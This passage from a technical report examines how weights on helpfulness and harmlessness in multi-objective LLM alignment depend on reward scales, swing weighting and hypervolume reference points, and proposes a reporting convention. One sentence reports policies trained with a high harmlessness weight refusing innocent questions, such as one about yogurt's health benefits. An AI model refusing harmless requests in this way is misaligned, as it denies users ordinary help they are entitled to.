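which is 1 if the person adjusts the weight fully and 0 if they don't adjust it at all. The table gives Monat's figures, including those for a 2005 study by Gedenk and Sattler. The last column applies each index to a user who puts 80% on harmlessness and then learns that the harmlessness range is half as wide. The correct new weight is 67%.

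| Study and method | Index | New harmlessness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 67% |
| Fischer, trade-off questions | 0.63–0.78 | 71–73% |
| Fischer, swing weights | 0.62 | 73% |
| von Nitzsch and Weber, mean | 0.34 | 77% |
| Gedenk and Sattler, mean | 0.34 | 77% |
| Fischer, direct importance ratings | 0.12 | 79% |

The values behind these averages vary widely, from 0.17 to 0.75 in von Nitzsch and Weber's study and from 0.07 to 0.73 in Gedenk and Sattler's. Of the five studies that Monat lists without an index, one found relatively high sensitivity. The other four, including one that used swing weighting, found little or none.

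Fischer's explanation is that people respond to the range when the question makes them compare amounts across objectives. This is a reason to prefer swing and trade-off questions, but no method is neutral. Fischer also found that trade-off questions gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did. Pöyhönen compared five methods that should in theory give the same weights and found that they did not, partly because people favor certain numbers, and those numbers differ by method.

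*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists range insensitivity among the biases that are hard to correct. It recommends showing people the ranges, using swing or trade-off questions, and checking one method against another. Two other biases on its list matter for assistants. People tend to give all objectives similar weights, and the weights they give depend on how an analyst groups the objectives. For example, if a settings page splits harmlessness into privacy, violence and medical risk, users may give the three together more weight than they would have given harmlessness alone.

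### Local and global ranges

A swing runs from a worst level to a best level, which can come from either a local or a global range. A local range covers only the options at hand. A global range is fixed in advance and runs from what a person considers terrible to what they consider excellent, even if no current option is that bad or that good.

Monat argues for global ranges with an example of three cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each. The most expensive car, an Accord, is the best on everything except price. On local ranges, the $200 difference counts as the full range of price, so the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins by 7.0 to 3.0. It still wins, by 5.07 to 4.94, if the buyer adjusts the weights using an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weights in Fischer's experiments. On global ranges, price runs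 from $12,000 to $20,000, mileage runs from 12 to 35 miles per gallon, and the expert ratings for performance and style stay on their original scale of 0 to 10. The Accord then wins by about 5.5 to 4.9 with the original weights.

Local ranges with correctly adjusted weights give the same exchange rates as global ranges with the original weights, so there is no algebraic reason to prefer either. The disagreement is over which question people can answer accurately. Monat argues that people have a stable sense of importance and are reluctant to revise it for each new set of options.

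To test this, Monat gave 42 students and staff a similar choice between three cars. With global ranges and importance weights, all of them ranked the Accord first, the middle car second and the Cavalier last. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the middle car but no better on anything else. With local ranges and swing weights, 41 ranked the Accord first, but six ranked the Cavalier above the middle car. The median swing weight on price was 0.33 where the two methods disagreed and 0.11 where they agreed. The participants whose rankings differed between methods seem to have answered the swing question as if it were about importance. Parnell and Trainor have noticed the same habit in students who say they understand swing weights.

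The result was similar for televisions, but the methods barely differed for electric guitars. Monat designed these choices to expose the weakness of local ranges and judged the answers against an expected ranking. A $100 difference is almost nothing on a global price scale, so the method using that scale was nearly certain to give the expected ranking. The experiments show that people under-adjust swing weights when a range is tiny, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary choices.

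There is also evidence against global ranges. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights people gave for specific ranges. Monat replies that their study never asked people for the extremes, so the ranges were local. Fischer defends local ranges because the available options may look almost identical on a global scale.

People's global ranges also differ. Monat's participants named prices from $22,000 to $60,000 as the worst they could imagine for a family sedan. If the buyers at those two extremes both consider $18,000 excellent, their ranges are $4,000 and $42,000. The same weight on price then makes a dollar count more than ten times as much for the first buyer as for the second. A global range therefore has to be stated, like any other range.

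For a language model, the local range can change with every release. If a new model stops giving its most dangerous answers, the harmlessness range shrinks, and a user who leaves the harmlessness weight at 80% will unknowingly demand more helpfulness in exchange for each harmlessness point given up. Standardizing rewards for every prompt, as MO-GRPO and GDPO do, creates a similar problem within a single training run, because the spread of the current responses acts as a local range while the weight stays fixed.

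Fixed global ranges avoid this if they are not too wide. If the worst harmlessness level is help with a weapon of mass destruction, the difference between a careful and a careless medical answer is a tiny fraction of the range, so even a large weight on harmlessness may give that difference little effect on the overall score.

Combining swing weights with global ranges doesn't count the range twice if the person compares swings across the same global ranges that the developer uses to rescale the rewards. Monat doubts that the two belong together because they appear to double-count the range, and leaves tests of the combination to future work. The combination is probably the best fit for an assistant, because the range stays the same between releases and the user can see what it covers.

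### Sliders and percentages for language models

A prompt such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in Lee and colleagues' MAESTRO states importance without giving a range. The accompanying instructions tell the model to give more priority to objectives with higher weights and define harmlessness as avoiding "harmful, unsafe, or unethical content", but they don't describe the worst or best response the user should have in mind.

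Sliders have the same gap. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), 11 of 12 participants preferred sliders for qualities that vary by degree, such as formality and humor. But participants reported having to learn what a slider's positions meant, especially when they found the extremes hard to imagine. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of personality sliders, one participant found it hard to picture the combined result of all the settings, and seven suggested ready-made personalities as starting points.

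No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people for swing or trade-off weights on a language model's objectives. Papers on multi-objective alignment usually make up the weights. For example, *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) simulates human preferences with 11 evenly spaced weightings for two rewards and 13 weightings for three. *UC-MOA* (2025) had twelve volunteers compare finished answers from two systems, rather than give weights, on five prompts that asked for humor or help. They preferred the paper's system in 46 of 60 votes.

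The closest study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analyzed data from 1,396 people who had rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, on scales from 0 to 100. Safety received an average importance rating of 80.5 and helpfulness 89.6. The same people then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models.

People who considered a quality more important did not, on average, give reliably more weight to the text features the researchers had chosen to represent it. They did give higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality, so the importance ratings carried some information. But adding them to a model that predicted which response a person would rate higher did not detectably improve its 65.8% accuracy. Concrete requests were more informative about length, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier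 conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

A narrow range of safety levels among the responses may be part of the explanation, though the study did not test this. Participants gave their chosen responses an average of 85 out of 100 for safety, the highest average of the seven qualities. If nearly all the responses were safe, a participant could consider safety vital and still have little reason to let it affect their ratings.

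Developers could also infer weights from choices. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) does this for ethical principles in AI systems with a discrete choice experiment. People repeatedly choose between options, and a statistical model estimates how much each attribute contributed to their choices. Applied to reward scores, this method would directly give an exchange rate, like the three helpfulness points that raters traded for one harmlessness point in the earlier example.

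Another option is to collect importance ratings and then correct them. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Curriculum-Based Course Timetabling with Continuity Across Semesters* (2026) surveyed 91 students and 60 lecturers, who scored each objective's importance from 0 to 10. The researchers divided each average score by the objective's typical size, which they found by solving the timetabling problem with every weight set to one. This gives definite exchange rates between the objectives, but they match people's preferences only if the respondents had those typical sizes in mind.

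An assistant could instead show a sample response at each end of every slider and ask which improvement matters more. The developer would score the samples with the reward models and divide each slider's weight by the difference between its two samples' scores.

In the first section's example about a senator's home address, the two responses differ by 10.09 points on helpfulness and 45.38 on harmlessness. If a user puts 0.8 on the harmlessness improvement and 0.2 on the helpfulness improvement, the exchange rate is $(0.8/45.38)/(0.2/10.09)$, or about 0.89 helpfulness points per harmlessness point. This is equivalent to a harmlessness weight of 47% on the raw rewards. Applying 80% directly to the raw rewards would set the rate at 4, about 4.5 times what the user asked for. One prompt is too few to set a range for a whole assistant, so a developer would need sample responses to many kinds of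 prompts and would have to check whether users' answers stay the same when the samples change.

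## Reporting weights and tradeoff curves so that they can be compared

Readers can't compare two papers by their weights alone. Tradeoff curves are easier to compare because each point shows the rewards a policy earned.

### Which curves can share a chart

A reader can plot two papers' curves on one chart if both report average rewards in raw points, from the same reward model versions and on the same prompts. The length limit and sampling settings should also match, since both can affect scores. How each paper normalized its rewards during training doesn't matter for this comparison.

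Curves in normalized units are directly comparable only if the papers used the same constants. Suppose two papers both apply min-max scaling to the earlier example, but the second paper's sample includes response D, the garbled text with a helpfulness score of −30. Response B then appears at (0.7, 0.7) in the first paper and at about (0.93, 0.7) in the second, and the refusal, C, moves from (0, 1) to (0.75, 1). The second system seems far more helpful, although the responses are identical. A reader can undo the scaling and compare the curves only if both papers state their minimum and maximum.

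Comparisons within one chart are safer. If one curve lies outside another, it still does after any positive linear rescaling of the axes. The size of the gap depends on the scale, however, so "dominates the baseline" is a more robust claim than "improves on it by 0.1".

Two reward models for the same objective can also disagree in ways that no constant can correct. Lee and colleagues rescored every method's responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the curve for Rewards-in-Context fell well inside those of the methods trained with reinforcement learning. On HH-RLHF, policies with a high harmlessness weight refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalized them.

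Two points labeled with the same weight may reflect different preferences, even on the same chart. A reader who compares two systems "at 0.5" may conclude that one training method makes models more cautious, when the only difference is the number used to divide the rewards. It is better to compare whole curves, or harmlessness at the same level of helpfulness.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

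Hypervolume depends on its reference point, which should be worse than every point on the front. For a single policy and two objectives, it is the area of a rectangle, $(J_1 - z_1)(J_2 - z_2)$, where $z$ is the reference point. If we multiply each reward by $c_i$ and the reference point along with it, every side of every rectangle stretches by the same factor, so

$$\mathrm{HV}' = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_d\,\mathrm{HV}.$$

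Scaling each objective to run from 0 to 1 multiplies every method's hypervolume by the same factor, so the ratios between methods do not change (*Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, 2023).

The ratios can change if the reference point stays fixed. Suppose method P produces one policy with average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards of (8, 0.5), and method Q produces one with (5, 0.9).

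| Harmlessness scale | Reference point | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | (−1, −1) | **13.5** | 11.4 |
| × 10 | (−1, −10) | **135** | 114 |
| × 10 | (−1, −1) | 54 | **60** |

Moving the reference point can reverse a ranking even without rescaling. In an example from *Dominance Move* (2017), one set of solutions leads a second by 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails it by 48 to 49 with another.

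A common reference point, according to *MOMAland* (2024), is an estimate of the worst possible value on each objective. Reward models often have no worst possible score, so Lee and colleagues take the lowest value that any compared method reached on each objective and subtract a tenth of the range. This reference point moves with the rewards, so linear rescaling would not change the ratios in their tables.

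However, it also depends on which methods are compared. Under this rule, P and Q tie when compared alone. If we add a third method that scores (5, 0), P leads by 1.95 to 0.30. If the third method scores (0, 0.5) instead, Q leads by 2.55 to 0.35. Neither third method is competitive, yet each determines whether P or Q wins. MAESTRO's hypervolume of 10.59 for harmlessness against helpfulness can therefore be compared with the other figures in the same column, but not with a figure from another paper.

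*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that a reference point near the best solutions gives weak methods a hypervolume of zero. It sets the point from random solutions instead, as does *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). If the random sample is fixed, the reference point doesn't change when someone adds a baseline. Alignment researchers could get the same benefit by publishing one reference point, in raw reward units, for each set of reward models and reusing it.

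### Average and worst-case weighted return

Hypervolume ignores the weight labels, so it can't show whether a system gives users the tradeoff they ask for. Lee and colleagues therefore also report the weighted return, which is the sum of the rewards a policy earned, each multiplied by the weight the user requested for it. They give its average over a grid of weights, its lowest value, and the gap between its highest and lowest values.

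All three depend on the reward scale. Suppose systems X and Y can both produce responses A, B and C, and we test them at harmlessness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. X produces A at weights up to 0.8, B at 0.9 and C at 1, which are the best choices on the raw scores. Y produces A at weights up to 0.2, B from 0.3 to 0.7 and C from 0.8, which are the best choices when helpfulness is divided by 10.

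| Measure | X, raw | Y, raw | X, helpfulness ÷ 10 | Y, helpfulness ÷ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average weighted return | **5.12** | 4.45 | 0.65 | **0.81** |
| Lowest weighted return | **1.0** | 0.8 | 0.2 | **0.7** |
| Gap, highest to lowest | **9.0** | 9.2 | 0.8 | **0.3** |

X wins on every weighted measure in raw points, but Y wins on all of them after the division. Their curves are identical and only the labels differ, so the weighted measures test which system was built for the evaluator's exchange rate. The gap, which is supposed to show whether a system serves some preferences worse than others, is especially easy to misread. In raw points, X has a gap of 9 even though it gives every user the best available response, because helpfulness is scored in larger numbers than harmlessness.

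Adding a constant to one reward shifts every system's return by the same amount at any given weight, so it can't change which system has the higher average across weights. The shift differs from one weight to another, though, so it can change which system has the higher minimum. The zero point therefore matters for worst-case return, as it does for max-min.

Papers also use "expected utility" for two different averages. In *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it is the average return of the policy that the system supplies for each weight vector, as in the table. In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it is the average return of the best policy anywhere on the front. By the second definition, X and Y tie at 5.12 in raw points and at 0.81 after the division, because each has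 the best response somewhere on its front. The second definition also depends on scale. Method P beats method Q by 4.25 to 2.95 in raw points, but Q beats P by 0.70 to 0.65 when helpfulness is divided by 10.

The measures also rank methods differently in practice. In MAESTRO's summarization test, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume (0.79) and the lowest worst-case return (−0.62) of the five methods, but the highest average weighted return (0.67). *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) had already cautioned that hypervolume can change without a significant change in expected utility.

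Some measures don't depend on reward scale. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that take a preference vector as input, reports the share of a system's solutions that none of its other solutions dominates. It also divides the system's hypervolume by that of the ideal front, which cancels the reward scales if the reference point is rescaled with the rewards. Nobody knows the ideal front of a language model, but the hypervolume of a published set of separately trained policies could serve as the denominator.

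### Two scales for one weight vector in MAESTRO

During training, the weights in MAESTRO multiply both the raw rewards that train the policy and the soft ranks that guide the adversary, which chooses the weight vectors to train on.

The choice of scale can change which preference the system serves worst. In raw points, System X's return is lowest at a harmlessness weight of 1, where it refuses. With helpfulness divided by 10, its return is lowest at 0.8, where it answers in full regardless of safety. An adversary using raw points would therefore train X on more requests for complete harmlessness, while one using the rescaled returns would concentrate on the users who wanted mostly harmless responses and got dangerous ones.

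The adversary doesn't have a fixed exchange rate either. Lee and colleagues show that when two responses' scores are close, the soft rank is nearly a straight line:

$$\sigma(\tau d) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\tau}{4}\,d,$$

where $d$ is the difference in reward. The slope is the same for every objective, so when all the gaps are small, the adversary uses nearly the same exchange rate as the policy. When the gaps are large, the scores approach ordinary ranks and the reward scale stops mattering. If one objective has small gaps and the other has large ones, the rate is somewhere in between and changes from batch to batch.

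Lee and colleagues infer that the adversary concentrates on near-equal weights because the raw weighted return is much lower there than at either extreme. But the adversary works with soft ranks, so low raw returns don't by themselves show where it concentrates. The distribution of weights it used would be better evidence.

None of this makes the method wrong, and the paper presents the rank-based score as a heuristic. A user should read "80% harmless, 20% helpful" on the policy's scale, where one raw harmlessness point is worth four raw helpfulness points. The paper's worst-case results also use the raw scale, so the tables measure success on a different scale from the one the adversary uses to search for poorly served preferences.

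### What recent papers report

The next table compares MAESTRO with three other recent systems and with Rewards-in-Context, a 2024 method that several later papers use as a baseline. Of the three, only *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has not appeared earlier in this report. It trains a small network to choose weights for each prompt while the language model learns to follow them.

| Paper | Reward models | Transform | Sample for the constants | β | Units of the curve |
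|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, MO-ODPO | Trained by the researchers on PaLM 2 | Linear, to roughly 0–1 | Not stated | 0.01 | Scaled rewards |
| Xu and colleagues | Short names such as "helpful" | Softmax of raw scores, to set weights | Each response's own scores | No penalty in its own training | Average reward scores |
| *MATO* | Two existing models, for evaluation only | Log-probability ratios in place of rewards | None needed | Cancels for given weights | Reward-model scores |
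| Lee and colleagues, MAESTRO | Full repository names | None for the policy, soft ranks for the adversary | Batches of eight responses | 0.2, with an adaptive target | Expected rewards |
| Yang and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context | Existing public models | Z-scores | Training dataset, without the constants | No penalty in its own training | Normalized rewards |

MAESTRO's entry is the most complete, and a reader could download its reward models and measure their scales, but its β is still uncertain. The paper gives a coefficient of 0.2 and a target of 3 for an adaptive controller. Such a controller normally adjusts the coefficient during training, so 0.2 is probably only the starting value.

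Readers can't convert MO-ODPO's weights to raw reward points without the missing normalization constants. Publishing those constants would help less than usual, because few outsiders could run the reward models.

The weights are a further problem in *Meta-Aligner* and in *Preference Orchestrator* by Liu and colleagues. Both derive target weights from a response's own scores:

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}.$$

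Suppose a response scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness, and $\tau$ is 1. The target weights are then 0.73 and 0.27. Multiplying the harmlessness score by 10 raises its target weight to more than 0.999. The system then multiplies the rewards by these weights, so the scale affects the result through both the weights and the rewards. The weights also depend on an additive constant for each prompt, which comparison data don't determine. Adding 1 to the original harmlessness score of every response to this prompt makes the two weights equal for this response, but changes no preference between responses.

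Xu and colleagues found that using these targets directly as training weights gave worse results than random weights. Dividing every reward by the same $\tau$ can make the weights more or less extreme, but it doesn't change one reward's scale relative to another's. Xu and colleagues nonetheless describe $\tau$ as a way to balance the scales of different reward models.

When the weights change during a response, as in MATO, or during training, as in the dynamic method of Lu and colleagues, no single weight vector describes the result. These papers would have to report how the weights changed, for example by giving the average and final values.

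### Guidance from reinforcement learning

Alignment research has no agreed standard for reporting reward scales or weights. The closest guidance comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, and it mostly concerns which summary measure to use.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends measures based on what a solution is worth to its user, because many other measures are hard to interpret in those terms. If that worth can be measured at deployment, as with revenue, researchers can compare systems on it directly. Otherwise, the guide suggests the average worth over a range of possible users, or the largest loss any of them would suffer from having only the set of policies being evaluated instead of every policy that might be optimal. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports several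 measures, on the grounds that no single one captures the quality of a front.

This is sound advice, but it assumes that the weights apply to known units, which is reasonable in a field with standard test environments. The treasure-hunting task from the previous section, for example, sets the value of each treasure and the penalty for each time step, so a weight of 0.8 means the same thing in every paper that keeps those rewards. Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*, count it as an advantage of weighted sums that people can state weights as percentages. Alignment researchers choose their own reward models, so they have no such shared units.

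### A reporting convention

Reporting seven items would let readers interpret a paper's weights and compare its curves with another paper's. The table shows these items for responses A, B and C, with helpfulness divided by 10. In each pair of numbers, helpfulness comes first.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward models and versions | Helpfulness model 1.0, harmlessness model 1.0 |
| Formula and constants | Helpfulness ÷ 10, harmlessness ÷ 1 |
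| Prompts and policy that supplied the constants | Ranges over A, B and C, sampled from the reference policy on one prompt |
| β and reference policy | 0.1 throughout, with one third each on A, B and C |
| Raw expected rewards at each plotted point | Harmlessness weight 0: (9.86, 0.03); weight 0.5: (6.57, 0.66); weight 1: (0.33, 0.99) |
| Best and worst values on the curve | Helpfulness 9.86 and 0.33, harmlessness 0.99 and 0.03 |
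| Exchange rate | 10 helpfulness points per harmlessness point at weight 0.5 |

The version of each reward model matters because an update can change the model's scale without changing its name, as happened between the two Skywork releases. If a paper gives only a nickname such as "harmless", readers can't be sure which model was used, let alone which version.

A reported normalization formula needs to include its constants, because a name such as "z-scores" or "min-max" doesn't determine the exchange rate between objectives. Listing the prompts and policy used to compute the constants lets another team reproduce them.

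Unless a paper reports β, readers can't tell whether one curve lies inside another because its method is weaker or its penalty is stronger. Papers with an adaptive penalty should also report its final value. The same β can restrain two kinds of system differently. Lee and colleagues compare experts, each trained on one reward, with a single policy trained on many weight vectors. If that policy's output didn't depend on the weights in its prompt, it would in effect be trained on each of the $M$ rewards at an average weight of $1/M$. Its β would then have to be $1/M$ of the experts' β to give each reward the same influence relative to the penalty.

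A paper with room for only one of the seven items should report the raw expected rewards. They let a reader redraw the curve in any units, recompute every summary measure with a new reference point, and place another system on the same chart. A table is better than a figure because readers of a figure have to estimate the numbers from the positions of dots. The table should also give the number of prompts and the uncertainty of each average.

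The best and worst values show what is at stake in the tradeoff and give users the range that swing weighting needs.

Readers could calculate the exchange rate from the weights and constants, but most won't, so it helps to state it. Developers will also probably notice a mistake when they have to write "0.4 helpfulness points per harmlessness point" that they might miss when writing "80% harmless". With more than two objectives, the paper can choose one as the unit and give the rate for each of the others.

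Some systems have no single exchange rate. If training standardizes rewards separately for each prompt, the paper can report the median rate and how much it varies between prompts. If training applies a nonlinear function to the rewards, the paper can give the rate at a few stated reward levels.

### Converting one paper's weights to another's scale

Suppose a second paper uses the same reward models and reference policy but divides the rewards by standard deviations measured on mostly innocent prompts (4 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness). A reader wants to know which weights in the second paper match equal weights in the first.

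In the first paper, equal weights set an exchange rate of 10. In the second, the exchange rate is 40 (4/0.1) times the ratio of the harmlessness weight to the helpfulness weight. To get a rate of 10 in the second paper, the harmlessness weight must be a quarter of the helpfulness weight, so "50% harmless" in the first paper corresponds to "20% harmless" in the second.

The reader also has to convert β to reproduce the policy. The effective weights are 0.05 and 0.5 in the first paper, and 0.2 and 2 in the second. The second pair is four times as large, so β must rise from 0.1 to 0.4. With that change, the second system should also earn 6.57 on helpfulness and 0.66 on harmlessness. If it doesn't, the remaining difference comes from the training method or from something the papers don't report.

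This conversion needs shared reward models, but a company that keeps its models private can still publish their scores on a fixed set of public responses, with several responses to each prompt. Another team could score the same responses with its own models and compare how much each set of scores varies within a prompt. If the team's helpfulness scores vary five times as much as the company's, one point on the company's scale is worth roughly five on the team's. The conversion is only approximate, because the two models will sometimes rank responses differently, but it is much more accurate than assuming that both papers' weights mean the same thing.
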